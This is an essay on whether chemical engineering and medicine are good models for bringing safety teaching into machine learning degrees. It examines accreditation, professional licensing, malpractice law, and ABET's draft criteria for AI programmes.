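# Why chemical engineering and medicine may be poor models for machine learning safety education

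## How did safety become part of chemical engineering and medical training?

Safety education teaches the people who build or run a technology to foresee, measure and reduce the harm it can do. Chemical engineering and medicine both made it a required part of training. Chemical engineering students learn process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from plants. Young doctors learn patient safety, which deals with harm caused by care itself, such as a wrong dose or an operation on the wrong knee. Machine learning (ML), the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data, has no comparably strong requirement. People who want ML students to learn AI safety, the study and practice of preventing harm from AI systems, often point to the two older fields as models. The scope of AI safety is disputed and can range from ordinary malfunctions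 to loss of human control.

Both fields were late to require safety teaching. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) traces the American history of process safety teaching through decades of course surveys. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) surveyed university courses from 1965 to 1993 and asked very little about process safety. Its 1972 survey listed the criteria engineers use to make decisions and did not include process safety. Industry became alarmed after a gas leak from a pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and a Center for Chemical Process Safety opened the next year. Teachers began asking for safety topics in their textbooks only around 1990, and a binding rule took two more decades.

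In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine alarmed the medical profession by estimating that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The body that accredits American hospital training now includes a section on patient safety in its requirements for every specialty.

### How a rule reaches a practitioner

Accreditation is an outside body's periodic judgement that a degree programme meets published standards. ABET is the main accreditor of engineering and computing degrees in the United States. To get its approval, an engineering department must show, among other things, that its students learn to design with public health, safety and welfare in mind.

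ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) sets standards for all programmes and adds program criteria for particular disciplines. Under the civil engineering criteria, for example, the curriculum must have students explain the professional responsibilities of a civil engineer, "including licensure and safety". The degree's title determines which program criteria apply, so a degree with "chemical" in its name must meet the chemical engineering criteria, and one that names two specialties must meet both sets.

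Licensure is a legal rule that only people who hold a licence may do certain work. Anyone who performs surgery in a US state without a medical licence commits an offence, even if they do it well. Title protection is weaker and restricts only what people may call themselves. In Britain anyone may draw up plans for a house, but only people on the official register may use the title "architect" in business.

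Safety requirements reach practitioners through four steps. An outside body writes a requirement, the degree programme must show that it complies, the student must complete the degree, and the practitioner needs the degree to work. If the university does not need accreditation, or people can enter the field without the degree, a requirement may never reach practitioners.

### The physician

The Liaison Committee on Medical Education accredits the US medical schools that award the MD, and a parallel commission accredits schools of osteopathic medicine, whose graduates have the same right to practise. Students must also pass a national examination in several stages, which for MD students is the United States Medical Licensing Examination. After graduating, they enter a residency, a period of paid, supervised hospital work in a programme approved by the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical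 Education. Most state medical boards require at least a year of residency before granting a full licence, and residency in most specialties lasts three years or longer.

The accreditors are private bodies, and in principle a school could refuse their inspections. In practice, state licensing law prevents this, because graduates of an unaccredited American school could not get licences and the school would soon have no applicants. Doctors who trained abroad need a separate certificate and, in most cases, an American residency, where they follow the same hospital-training rules as everyone else. The residency accreditor's rules on patient safety therefore apply to nearly every new doctor in the country.

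### The chemical engineer

In December 2007, a runaway reaction at T2 Laboratories, a small chemical maker in Jacksonville, Florida, caused an explosion that destroyed the plant and killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents and can recommend changes but not require them, looked into what the engineers had learned as students. In 2009 it recommended that AIChE, ABET's lead society for chemical engineering, work with ABET to add "reactive hazard analysis" to the undergraduate curriculum. This is the study of reactions that can give off heat or gas faster than the equipment can handle. Ford and colleagues date the resulting change in the program criteria to 2011.

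ABET's chemical engineering criteria for 2026–27 reviews require the curriculum to teach students to use chemistry and physics when they design, analyse and control processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes". That final phrase is the entire safety requirement. It is broader than the Board's request, because it covers all process hazards and not only reactive ones, but it requires very little. ABET states that its curriculum requirements name subject areas and "do not prescribe specific courses", so a department may meet the clause with a full course or with a few lectures spread over several courses. A rewording that ABET has put out for public comment would add a list of core topics, from thermodynamics to separations, and leave the hazards phrase unchanged.

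ABET requires a university to "demonstrate clearly" that its programme meets the criteria, but only if the university seeks accreditation, and no general law obliges a chemical engineering department to do so. Students complete the degree because employers expect one. The law mostly does not require a licence to practise either. States generally require one for engineers who offer services to the public, but under the industrial exemption, a set of state rules for engineers whom a company employs to work on its own products, a chemical engineer can spend a whole career designing reactors without one.

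ABET's criteria show the same contrast between engineering disciplines. Civil engineering students must be able to explain licensure, and their design instructors must be qualified by a licence or by education and design experience. The chemical engineering criteria contain neither requirement.

Chemical engineering degrees came to require safety teaching even though their legal link to licensing was weak. Licensing may still have played a part. State boards generally look for an ABET-accredited degree when an engineer applies for a licence, which gives departments one more reason to keep their accreditation, even if most of their graduates never apply. It is hard to tell from the history how much this mattered compared with habit, reputation and the wishes of employers.

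### Who wants machine learning to follow

ML researchers were considering borrowing from older engineering fields well before chatbots. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Varshney, then a researcher at IBM, defined safety in any field as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and uncertainty is not knowing the probabilities. Ordinary ML picks the model with the lowest average error on its training examples. This addresses risk but not uncertainty, because the training data may come from a different population than the one the model will be used on, or may contain no examples of some rare case.

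Varshney then took four strategies that engineers use across many industries and looked for the ML counterpart of each.

- Inherently safe design removes the hazard instead of controlling it, as when a chemical plant does without flammable materials. In ML the equivalent is to insist on models that people can interpret and to drop input features with no causal connection to the outcome.
- Safety reserves are the margin between the load a structure could bear and the load its designers expect. Write θ for whatever the designer does not know, R(h, θ) for the expected error of a model h in that situation, and R*(θ) for the lowest error possible had θ been known. A designer who wants a reserve chooses h to keep the worst case of R(h, θ) / R*(θ) small, over all values of θ.
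- Safe failure is what the safety valve on a boiler provides. A model can fail safely by declining to answer when it has little to go on and passing the case to a person.
- Procedural safeguards lie outside the design itself. Varshney's engineering examples are audits, training and posted warnings.

For ML, Varshney's versions of this last strategy are interfaces that steer users away from mistakes, and open code and data that outsiders can audit. Training is on the engineering list but has no ML counterpart. The paper contains a good deal that could be taught, but no account of how the teaching would come about. Varshney also distinguished applications where safety is paramount, such as medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing, from low-stakes ones, such as video compression or choosing the top story on a news portal. After ten years of argument over what recommendation systems do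 to their users, it looks odd to classify the news portal as low-stakes.

The comparison with bridges is more popular but harder to trace. Listeners attribute it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. In their account, civil engineering has no separate field of bridge safety because everyone who designs bridges learns to make them stand up. Russell made the same argument about nuclear fusion in a statement that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reproduced. He wrote that aligning AI with human values is "an intrinsic part of AI", much as containing the reaction is part of fusion research. He wanted the field to change its own goals, and thought regulation of basic research "both infeasible and misdirected". In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap. If safety is part of the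 definition of competent work, an ML course that leaves it out is a bad course, even if no rule requires it. Russell has also noted that the comparison is limited because bridges do not think or take part in a democracy.

Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made a different complaint, using bridges as his example. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. In an interview in *Why They're Worried* (2023), he said that civil engineers with a new kind of bridge "won't just build a bridge and let the public try it". Alan Winfield, a robot ethics specialist, made a similar point about railways in the same set of interviews. Both men objected to the way companies release products, and a better syllabus would fix that only if the people who learn from it also decide when to release.

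In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery firm, reported that one of their models had proposed some 40,000 possible chemical weapons in about six hours. They had never considered misuse until a conference invited them to speak about it. One of them later told an interviewer that newcomers to chemistry routinely hear about its misuse, while newcomers to machine learning do not. This account comes closest to the claim about education, but it rests on one scientist's experience of the two fields.

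*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US National Academies committee, draws on the safety record of aircraft, cars and nuclear plants. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The best image classifier the committee cites is wrong about 3 per cent of the time on a standard test, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is one error in a billion. The committee does not expect better model training alone to close that gap. It wants engineers to build systems that stay safe when the ML component is wrong, for instance by adding radar that still works when the camera misreads a scene.

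The divide between ML researchers and safety engineers is an obstacle, as are error rates. The National Academies committee found "minimal interaction" between the two groups, and its members described their differences to Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*. Thomas Dietterich said that ML researchers care about average accuracy, while safety engineers care about the worst case. George Pappas, the chair, added that safety engineers narrow the conditions in which a system may operate, whereas ML researchers want a model that works everywhere. The committee proposes a new engineering discipline, with graduate-level courses that combine ML design, system safety and the study of how people and machines work together. Another member, Jonathan How, wanted companies to teach their current engineers.

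The committee did make a proposal about teaching, but it considered only physical harm from systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and did not focus on chatbots. It listed chemical plants among the places where control systems must not fail, but did not draw on how chemical engineers came to learn about hazards. It called for courses without naming an accreditor or licence that would make anyone offer them.

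*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls views of this kind "the Engineering Conception" of AI safety. Some who hold it claim only that AI developers should apply the lessons of safety engineering. That can be true even if ML can't make safety part of its degrees the way chemical engineering or medicine did, because a field can adopt another field's methods without the institutions that taught them.

Testing the stronger claim requires identifying the adoption mechanism, which is whatever causes teaching content to enter courses and stay there, such as a rule, an exam, a free textbook or demand from employers. ML differs from chemical engineering and medicine in many ways, but a difference matters only if the adoption mechanism depended on the feature that ML lacks. For example, ML has no licence. This is a serious problem for the medical model, because licensing enforces the requirements through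 which patient safety reaches new doctors. It matters less for the chemical engineering model, because the hazards clause entered degrees while the industrial exemption let plant engineers work unlicensed. Licensing may still have mattered there if it indirectly supported accreditation.

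## Is machine learning a profession, and could licensing make it one?

A doctor who skips the required training cannot get a licence to practise. Machine learning has no such licence, and it differs from medicine in other ways that may matter as much. Mittelstadt (2019) describes four of them in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, a paper about ethics statements rather than courses. By then at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that many closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, which ask doctors to respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and act justly. The resemblance made the new principles look promising, but Mittelstadt argued that the medical principles had been influential because of supporting conditions in medicine that AI development lacked.

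### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Doctors share the aim of protecting their patients' health, and they have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. Most people who develop AI work for private companies, which owe that kind of duty to their shareholders, and AI development has no equivalent of the patient. When a bank buys a model that scores loan applicants, the model may harm the applicants, but its developer has no duty to put their interests first. Mittelstadt anticipated the objection that hospitals also have budgets and drug companies also seek profit. He thought the similarity was superficial because strict regulation stops those institutions from putting their finances ahead of patients, and no unified body of law does the same for AI.

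Medicine also has a long record of failures, and doctors rewrote their norms after the worst of them. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt with professional conduct and told doctors to do their patients good. Later versions gave much more weight to what patients want. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such past. They also seldom see the people their systems hurt, and may never hear what a model did after its release, whereas a surgeon usually finds out when an operation has gone wrong. Even when someone notices a fault, a large team can rarely trace it to one member's decision.

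In daily practice, doctors seldom reason from high-level principles. They follow hospital policies and past cases, which professional societies, ethics committees and accreditors have worked out and revised over many years. Software developers have methods with a similar purpose, such as value-sensitive design, which brings the values and interests of affected people into the design process. But researchers had tried these methods mostly in universities. The methods take time and money, and Mittelstadt saw little reason to expect a company to keep using them once they interfered with a release.

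The last difference is accountability. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. The two largest computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, can at most expel a member, who can keep working.

Both societies have codes of ethics, and Mittelstadt cited an experiment on the ACM's. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave software engineering students and professional developers short descriptions of dilemmas at work, and told some of them to consider the code when deciding. These participants made much the same choices as those who had not seen the code. Mittelstadt also cited a meta-analysis of studies on codes in other occupations, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them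 part of their culture.

The ACM experiment does not prove that teaching ethics or safety is useless, because participants had the ACM code in front of them for only minutes, which is a poor substitute for a course. The meta-analysis is more worrying for people who want safety courses, because it suggests that graduates' knowledge of hazards may have little effect at a company that does not ask them to use it.

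The lightest version of the medical model is an oath. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025), the surgeon Dana Suskind proposed one after watching her son recite the medical version at his medical school. She named it the Hinton Oath, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Engineers would promise, among other things, not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. Suskind offered the wording as a starting point and attached no licence or penalty to it. An oath might make students take safety more seriously. But medical students who swear theirs are about to enter a field where a board can end their careers, so it is hard to say how much of the oath's force comes from the words.

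### Which differences matter for teaching

Not all of Mittelstadt's four differences affect what courses teach, and chemical engineering helps show which do. A chemical engineer at a refinery works for a company and is not obliged to put the people who live next to the plant ahead of it, in the way that a doctor must put the patient first. Universities still came to teach process safety. So the lack of a common aim cannot be what keeps safety out of ML courses, although it may make it harder for graduates to act on what they have learned.

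Professional history has more to do with what students learn. Mittelstadt describes how principles developed after twentieth-century research scandals became part of medical training, because doctors shared an account of what had gone wrong and wanted their successors to know it. Chemical engineers had the disasters at Bhopal and, later, T2 Laboratories. In 2019 Mittelstadt found no comparable moment in AI after which developers recognised their obligations and turned them into specific duties. The lack of proven methods affects teaching even more directly, because lecturers need methods to teach.

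Medicine and chemical engineering differ in accountability, since most chemical engineers, unlike doctors, can work without a licence. Treating Mittelstadt's comparison as a complete explanation of why medicine teaches ethics and ML does not makes chemical engineering hard to explain.

Published replies have mostly disputed how much principles need these supports. In a 2022 commentary on AI ethics, Elizabeth Seger accepted that developers cannot easily derive rules from principles, but argued that the main value of principles lies in their influence on the culture of the people who do the work. If she is right, principles might be worth teaching even without enforcement, to shape what newcomers regard as normal. Mittelstadt acknowledged that centuries of medical standards had not prevented negligence, and valued the standards partly because they let people recognise it.

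One of his recommendations for changing AI development was to license the developers of high-risk AI. He thought it odd that governments license doctors and other professionals but not the people who build systems to replace their judgement. Licensing everyone who works on AI would be very difficult, so he suggested starting with developers of systems that carry elevated risk or that public bodies use, such as facial recognition for the police. He also warned that few had adopted earlier proposals to license computing professionals, and that ethical failures come from companies and business models as well as individual developers.

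### Sharma's proposal

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, describes what a broader licence might look like. The paper begins with the tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course. One team of reviewers found that only five of 731 tools had performed adequately in sound studies. Another team examined 62 that used chest images and judged none fit for clinical use. The developers had made basic errors in training and testing. Hospitals used some of the tools anyway, and the makers of one reported that sixteen hospitals were screening 1,300 patients a day with it. Sharma thinks engineers who could lose their livelihoods for such errors would have hesitated to sell the tools.

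Under Sharma's proposal, nobody could build commercial AI products without a licence. Applicants would need some standard training and would have to demonstrate competence. Once licensed, they would have to follow technical and ethical rules, and a board could fine, suspend or strike off anyone who broke them. Sharma wants a single federal board, because AI products cross state lines, and she wants it to include members of the public as well as engineers.

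The board's first job would be to decide who counts as an AI engineer. People who train models certainly would, but those who assemble training data or test finished models might not. Sharma would leave such decisions to the board rather than write them into law, so that they could change. She points out that nurse practitioners now do work that only physicians once did, and thinks AI engineering might develop similar tiers.

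Sharma says that very few AI degrees make safety, security or ethics compulsory, and she wants all of them to. She draws on the sociology of professions to describe how a profession usually forms. Universities begin to offer similar degrees, then practitioners form associations that write professional codes, and finally the law closes the field to people without a licence. If ML follows the same order, safety courses have to come before licensing and cannot depend on it. Later, a licensing board could refuse to recognise degrees that leave safety out, which is roughly how the medical profession controls its schools.

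Sharma argues that the field's immaturity is the reason to license ML engineers, because licensing would force them to pool what they already know and turn it into standards. Many people doubt that a licensing board would have anything to enforce, since engineers disagree about what good practice is, but Sharma says no profession has complete standards. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and accountants had to improvise when clients began to hold cryptocurrency. A rule that forbids the worst practices is useful even while experts dispute the rest.

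Sharma's main illustration is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Thousands of experts worked on it for six years, tested draft standards in clinics and invited public comment. By comparison, she finds the existing AI standards "threadbare". The example helps her case less than it seems to, because the psychiatrists who wrote the manual already belonged to a licensed profession with its own training programmes and journals. Their work is evidence that an established profession can settle its disputes, but Sharma needs to show that licensing can produce agreement in a field that has little of it, which is harder.

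Sharma deals more carefully with the danger that licensed engineers would use the system to keep competitors out. She accepts that some licences are hard to justify. For example, American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She also accepts that state medical boards have too little money and staff to police doctors properly, and that doctors have used their majorities on these boards to limit entry to the profession. She proposes a well-funded federal board on which practising engineers hold no more than half the seats, with enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law can apply to state licensing boards, which gives the Commission a way to intervene.

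A larger gap in the proposal is its exemption for academic research and open-source development. Sharma reasons that engineers doing this work are not building systems for the public, much as a physician doing laboratory research is not practising medicine. That distinction works well for a company that sells a diagnostic tool, but less well for a general-purpose model, which may begin as research and later be sold with few changes, or be published for anyone to download and adapt. Some of the people with the most influence over how such a model behaves might therefore never need a licence.

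Discipline is another difficulty for licensing. In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, Claudia Haupt, a legal scholar who studies professional advice, considers what happens when software takes over an adviser's role. She concludes that regulators might discipline the programmers, but that this makes less sense the more a system's bad advice comes from what it has learned rather than from what anyone wrote. A board could still punish a developer for careless testing, but it would struggle to punish one for an outcome that no competent colleague would have foreseen.

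Sharma expects professionalisation to take years. As of October 2026, the federal board she proposed has not been created, and American engineers do not need a licence to train or sell a model.

### Malpractice law without a licence

Sharma counts Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, among the sceptics. She reads him as doubting that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard, because the field is new and its experts disagree. Choi does have doubts, but in *AI Malpractice* (2024) he takes nearly the opposite view of expert disagreement, since he thinks malpractice law exists for occupations whose experts disagree.

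In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, but in a malpractice case it may decide only whether the defendant departed from the customs of the profession. It normally needs other members of the profession to testify about those customs. A doctor who followed a minority school of thought can still win. According to Choi, courts limit juries this way because some patients die even when the doctor does everything right, and jurors will be tempted to find fault when a patient has died.

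Choi sets three conditions for giving an occupation the special legal treatment that medicine receives. Its practitioners must rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes must be unavoidable as a result, and society must need the service badly enough to accept them. He argues that degrees, licences and codes of ethics are "neither sufficient nor necessary". American courts began to judge doctors by professional custom when medicine had little prestige and rival schools of doctors were fighting one another. If Choi has the history right, medicine received some of its special legal treatment before it had most of the features on Mittelstadt's list.

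Choi believes that software developers meet all three conditions, but he finds the case for AI developers less clear. They choose a network design and training parameters largely by trial and error, and often cannot say why one choice works better than another, so judgement matters. But much of the work is routine, people can measure a model's errors more easily than those of ordinary software, and developers make fewer decisions that a court would need to examine. He expects experts to agree on more as the field advances. Harm is unavoidable because a model only approximates the world.

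Choi's reservation is about the third condition. In 2024 he did not think society depended on AI the way it depends on medicine, law or ordinary software. He also wondered why the law should let AI developers govern themselves when some of the most prominent were warning of catastrophe and asking for a slowdown. For the time being he preferred strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm their systems do, however careful they were. American law treated aviation that way in the early twentieth century, when flying was dangerous and few people needed it. Choi expected this to change as AI became common, and two years of growing use in offices, schools and hospitals have made his reservation the most dated part of his argument.

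The malpractice standard would give safety teaching indirect legal weight, even without licensing. A court would judge developers by what competent developers customarily do, and courses help form those customs. If ML students routinely learned to test a model for some hazard before release, a developer who skipped the test would be easier to sue.

Malpractice law works only if the field's customs are good. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who reviewed Choi's article for Jotwell, imagined a suit against OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT helped cause. Under the ordinary standard, a jury could decide that the company's precautions were inadequate. Under the professional standard, OpenAI could argue that it took more precautions than most of its competitors and so exceeded custom. A field that teaches little safety will have weak customs, and malpractice law would then protect developers who met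 them. Malpractice law could strengthen existing safety teaching, but it seems a poor way to start it.

### The software engineering examination

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, responded to an early version of Sharma's article in a short post, *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024). He had "mixed feelings". He saw the appeal of licensing, but it had never seemed feasible to him and he was not sure it was feasible now. He gave no reasons, but software engineers have already tried a licence, and their experience provides some reasons for doubt.

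Texas has regulated engineers since 1937, when a gas explosion killed nearly 300 pupils and teachers at a school in New London. In 1998 it became the first state to license software engineers. The ACM opposed this the following year. Its council thought licensing was premature because software engineers had not agreed on what a competent practitioner needs to know, and it doubted that licensing would make software more reliable. The IEEE Computer Society disagreed and worked with the Texas board to make licensing possible elsewhere.

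The rest of the chronology comes from *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), published by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which helped develop the exam. At first, experienced people in Texas could get the licence without an exam. The state board closed that route in 2006, and for the next seven years applicants had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. To change this, NSPE, the IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA and the Texas board formed a consortium. From 2007 they worked with NCEES, the council that sets licensing exams for state boards, to promote the new licence. The software engineering exam opened in 2013.

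The licensing exam for software engineers drew only 81 candidates in its first five annual sittings, when more than a million Americans worked as software developers. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, while the exam for naval architects and marine engineers, a far smaller occupation, had 55.

NCEES policy requires a committee to review an exam's history and advise the board on whether to continue it when fewer than 50 people take it for the first time in two consecutive sittings. NCEES kept the exam for agricultural and biological engineers even though it had only 37 first-time candidates in April 2017. The committee reviewed the software exam in January 2018, considered whether it could attract more people, and recommended ending it. The board agreed in February, and NCEES held the last sitting in April 2019.

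Part of the trouble was that candidates for any professional exam of this kind first had to pass a general one, the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which most engineers take around graduation. Aaron Collins, an associate dean of engineering at Mercer University in Georgia, pointed out that many competent software engineers have backgrounds that do not prepare them for it. Those who could pass it had an alternative in the computer engineering exam, which already covered software in embedded systems (the computers inside cars, medical devices and other machines). Collins recommended that exam as the remaining way to become licensed.

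Tim Miller, who ran exams at NCEES, gave NSPE a more basic reason, which was that few people with software engineering degrees were taking even the general exam. Where state boards do not regulate software engineering, he said, "it's tough to get people to take the exam". Employers did not ask for the title that a programmer would gain by passing, and programmers without it were already doing the same work.

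This evidence is limited because the Texas board and its allies tested a licence that almost nobody needed, rather than a law that reserves some kind of software for licensed people, as the law reserves surgery for doctors. If a state allowed only licensed engineers to sell facial recognition to its police, as Mittelstadt's suggestion would imply, companies that wanted the contracts would find people to sit the exam. The episode does show that a licence will not spread through an occupation merely because it exists, and that an exam built on the traditional engineering curriculum is a poor fit for people who write software. The exam would probably suit the many people in ML who trained in mathematics, physics or statistics no better.

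### The title "engineer"

Regulators have also tried the weaker tool of title protection. In Alberta, as in the other Canadian provinces, only members of the official engineering body may call themselves engineers. The Alberta body asked a court to stop Jobber, an Edmonton company that makes software for tradespeople, from using "software engineer" as a job title. Alberta's technology companies had already complained to the premier that the restriction made it harder to recruit, since companies in other countries use the title freely.

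In November 2023 the court ruled for Jobber. The judge found that the company's staff were not practising engineering as the law defined it, and saw no evidence that the title "software engineer" endangered the public. The provincial legislature then changed the law to let people use the title without a licence.

Even a victory for the engineers' body would have done little for safety, because Jobber could have renamed its staff "developers" without changing their work or education. Title protection can affect training when customers look for the title before they hire someone, but few users of an app know the job titles of the people who wrote it.

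### Chemical engineers without licences

Like software developers, many American engineers work without a licence. Most states have some version of the industrial exemption, which covers plant engineers. The usual justification is that the company is responsible for the results, since customers can sue it and government inspectors can visit its plants. An independent consultant's client has less protection, so the state requires the consultant to be licensed.

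The exemption covers most chemical engineering jobs, since chemical engineers tend to work for companies that make fuels, plastics, drugs or food. It is hard to say exactly how many hold a licence, because most states license professional engineers in general and do not count them by discipline, but exam figures allow a rough estimate. In April 2017, 317 people took the chemical engineering exam for the first time. Candidates usually need about four years of experience, so most of them had probably graduated around 2012, when American universities were awarding about seven thousand chemical engineering degrees a year. That suggests perhaps one graduate in twenty attempted the exam. The share who passed would be lower, though the share who attempted it would be higher among graduates who stayed in engineering, since many leave for other work.

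ABET's hazards clause applies to all students on an accredited course, including the great majority who will never apply for a licence, so pressures other than licensing probably helped safety teaching to spread. Since 1992, for example, US federal rules have required companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse the hazards of their processes, which gave those companies good reason to hire graduates who already knew how.

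One argument for licensing is that its exams can influence teaching even if few of the people who take them ever become licensed. The Fundamentals of Engineering exam for chemical engineers includes questions on safety, health and the environment, and some departments encourage final-year students to take it because the results help to show ABET what the students have learned. But this influence depends on departments wanting ABET's accreditation. A department that did not care about accreditation could ignore the exam, as software developers ignored theirs.

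## Can accreditation do for machine learning what it did for chemical engineering?

ABET has nearly finished its first program criteria, or field-specific accreditation standards, for degrees in AI and ML. Until now, an artificial intelligence degree had to meet only the general standards for computing to be accredited. ABET made teaching about hazards compulsory in chemical engineering through that field's program criteria, and it is now using the same kind of standard for ML. The effect will depend on how the ML criteria are worded and how many departments have to follow them.

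### The first criteria for AI degrees

CSAB, whose members include the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, is the lead society for most computing subjects and drafts their program criteria, as AIChE does for chemical engineering. In October 2024 ABET's board made CSAB the lead society for AI and ML as well, though CSAB had no date at that point for finishing the criteria. A draft must pass one of ABET's commissions and go through public comment before a separate group of delegates decides whether to adopt it.

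CSAB had meanwhile proposed requiring every accredited computer science degree to give "substantial coverage" to AI, which would have affected many more students. Its board dropped the idea in February 2025 after reading the public's comments. The same package would have added software engineering, human-computer interaction and sustainable computing, so people may have objected to overcrowding the curriculum rather than to AI. A computer science department can still get ABET's approval without teaching any ML.

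ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) includes draft criteria for AI and ML degrees, which ABET released on 24 October 2025 and left open for comment until June 2026. A degree with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or a similar term in its title would need at least 42 semester credit hours of AI coursework, about a third of a four-year American degree, and nine hours of mathematics and statistics. The coursework would have to cover seven fundamental topics, of which six are technical, such as programming, data engineering and ML, and the seventh is "Ethics and responsible AI".

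ABET's computing commission approved a revised version in July 2026, which appears in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026). The seventh topic is now "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI", and graduates must be able to evaluate AI systems as well as design and implement them. Ordinary computing courses count towards the 42 hours. The revised version no longer requires a separate major project, although the general criteria still require a comprehensive project in every computing degree.

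Of these changes, adding "secure" probably helps safety most, because it gives departments a reason to teach how an attacker can corrupt a model's training data or make it ignore its instructions. The new requirement to evaluate adds less than it seems to, because every accredited computing degree must already teach students to evaluate what they build. A student can also measure a model's accuracy carefully without considering whom the model might hurt.

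The delegates were due to take the final vote on 6 November 2026, and CSAB expected them to approve the July text. On that timetable, reviewers would first apply the criteria in the 2027–28 cycle, three years after CSAB took on the subject. The chemical engineering clause took about as long, counting from the T2 explosion to the new criteria, but an accident investigator had asked for it, and the change was entirely about hazards. The AI criteria were written because universities had started to offer AI degrees and someone had to decide what those degrees should contain, not because of an accident. Responsible AI was one of many items they covered.

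### What a department would have to show

A department that wants accreditation writes a detailed report on its own programme. A team of volunteers, recruited with the lead society's help, then visits and looks at syllabuses and marked student work. The criteria limit what the team can reasonably demand.

In chemical engineering, the hazards phrase is part of the requirement on design, analysis and control, so the natural places for a reviewer to look for hazards teaching are the reactor course and the final design project. If students design a reactor that gives off heat, the reviewer can ask for work in which a student calculated what would happen if the cooling water stopped. A department whose students only worked out the reactor's size and cost has a weak case, even if it also runs a lecture on famous accidents.

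The AI criteria list responsible AI as a separate topic from "Design and implementation of AI solutions". If students build a model to predict which emergency patients need a doctor first, their instructor could grade the project on accuracy alone, and their university could cover responsible AI with a few weeks on fairness and security in another course. A reviewer might think this was poor teaching, but would have trouble naming a criterion that it broke.

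Neither the October draft nor the July text contains the words "safety", "hazard" or "risk". ABET also leaves "responsible AI" undefined. One department could read it as covering tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep control of autonomous systems, another could read it as covering copyright and privacy, and a reviewer would accept either reading.

ABET's other computing criteria were closer to the chemical engineering approach. Data science students must apply concepts including ethics and governance throughout a project, from collecting the data to deploying the model. Cybersecurity students must apply concepts such as risk and adversarial thinking, which means planning for an opponent who is trying to break the system. CSAB could have written the AI criteria in the same way with a single line, such as "the design, implementation and evaluation of AI systems, including the hazards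 associated with these systems".

The general criteria widen the gap. Every accredited engineering programme must teach students to design with public health and safety in mind, and ABET's definition of engineering design includes "considering risks". The corresponding computing standard is that students can build something that meets "a given set of computing requirements", which covers safety only if whoever sets the requirements includes it. Computing students must also learn to make judgements based on legal and ethical principles, and must study security, privacy and the effects of computing on society. This is a fair amount of relevant material, but a department can teach all of it separately from the courses in which students learn to build things.

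The two fields also differ in what departments must assess. ABET distinguishes between topics, which a curriculum has to cover, and outcomes, which the department has to assess regularly, using the results to improve its teaching. Responsible AI and the hazards of chemical processes are both topics. But a chemical engineering department must also assess whether students can design with safety in mind, and their work on hazards is the obvious evidence. An AI department will have to assess whether students can design, implement and evaluate AI systems that "solve complex problems". It could do so without testing anything about safety, except what comes up when it assesses students' ethical judgement.

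A separate topic is easy to find on a syllabus and awkward to leave out, whereas a chemical engineering department might meet the hazards clause with one homework problem and a page in the design report. An AI department that took the seventh topic seriously could teach a whole course on it and give its students more than many chemical engineers get. But the wording sets only a minimum, which enthusiastic departments in either field will exceed, so the difference matters most in reluctant departments. An ML lecturer there can leave responsible AI to somebody else, while a chemical engineering lecturer has to cover hazards in the courses that students regard as the core of the subject.

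Neither field's accreditation criteria require the people who teach safety to be experts in it. The AI criteria have no rule about who teaches, although accredited computer science departments must have some full-time staff with doctorates in computer science. The proposed rewording of the chemical engineering criteria would require lecturers to be trained in how to teach, but that training need not cover process safety.

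### What the hazards clause changed

In 2006 a process safety centre at Texas A&M University surveyed 180 American chemical engineering departments. Only 11 per cent required students to learn process safety, and another 13 per cent offered it as an elective. The Chemical Safety Board used these figures in its report on the T2 explosion to argue that most new engineers had never learned to recognise a runaway reaction.

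The survey came more than twenty years after Bhopal and fourteen years after federal rules gave companies a legal need for the skill. If it was roughly right, only about a quarter of departments offered the subject despite these pressures. The true share may be higher, since some departments probably taught hazards inside other courses without counting them. Even so, it is hard to argue that every chemical engineering department would have taught the subject without an accreditation rule.

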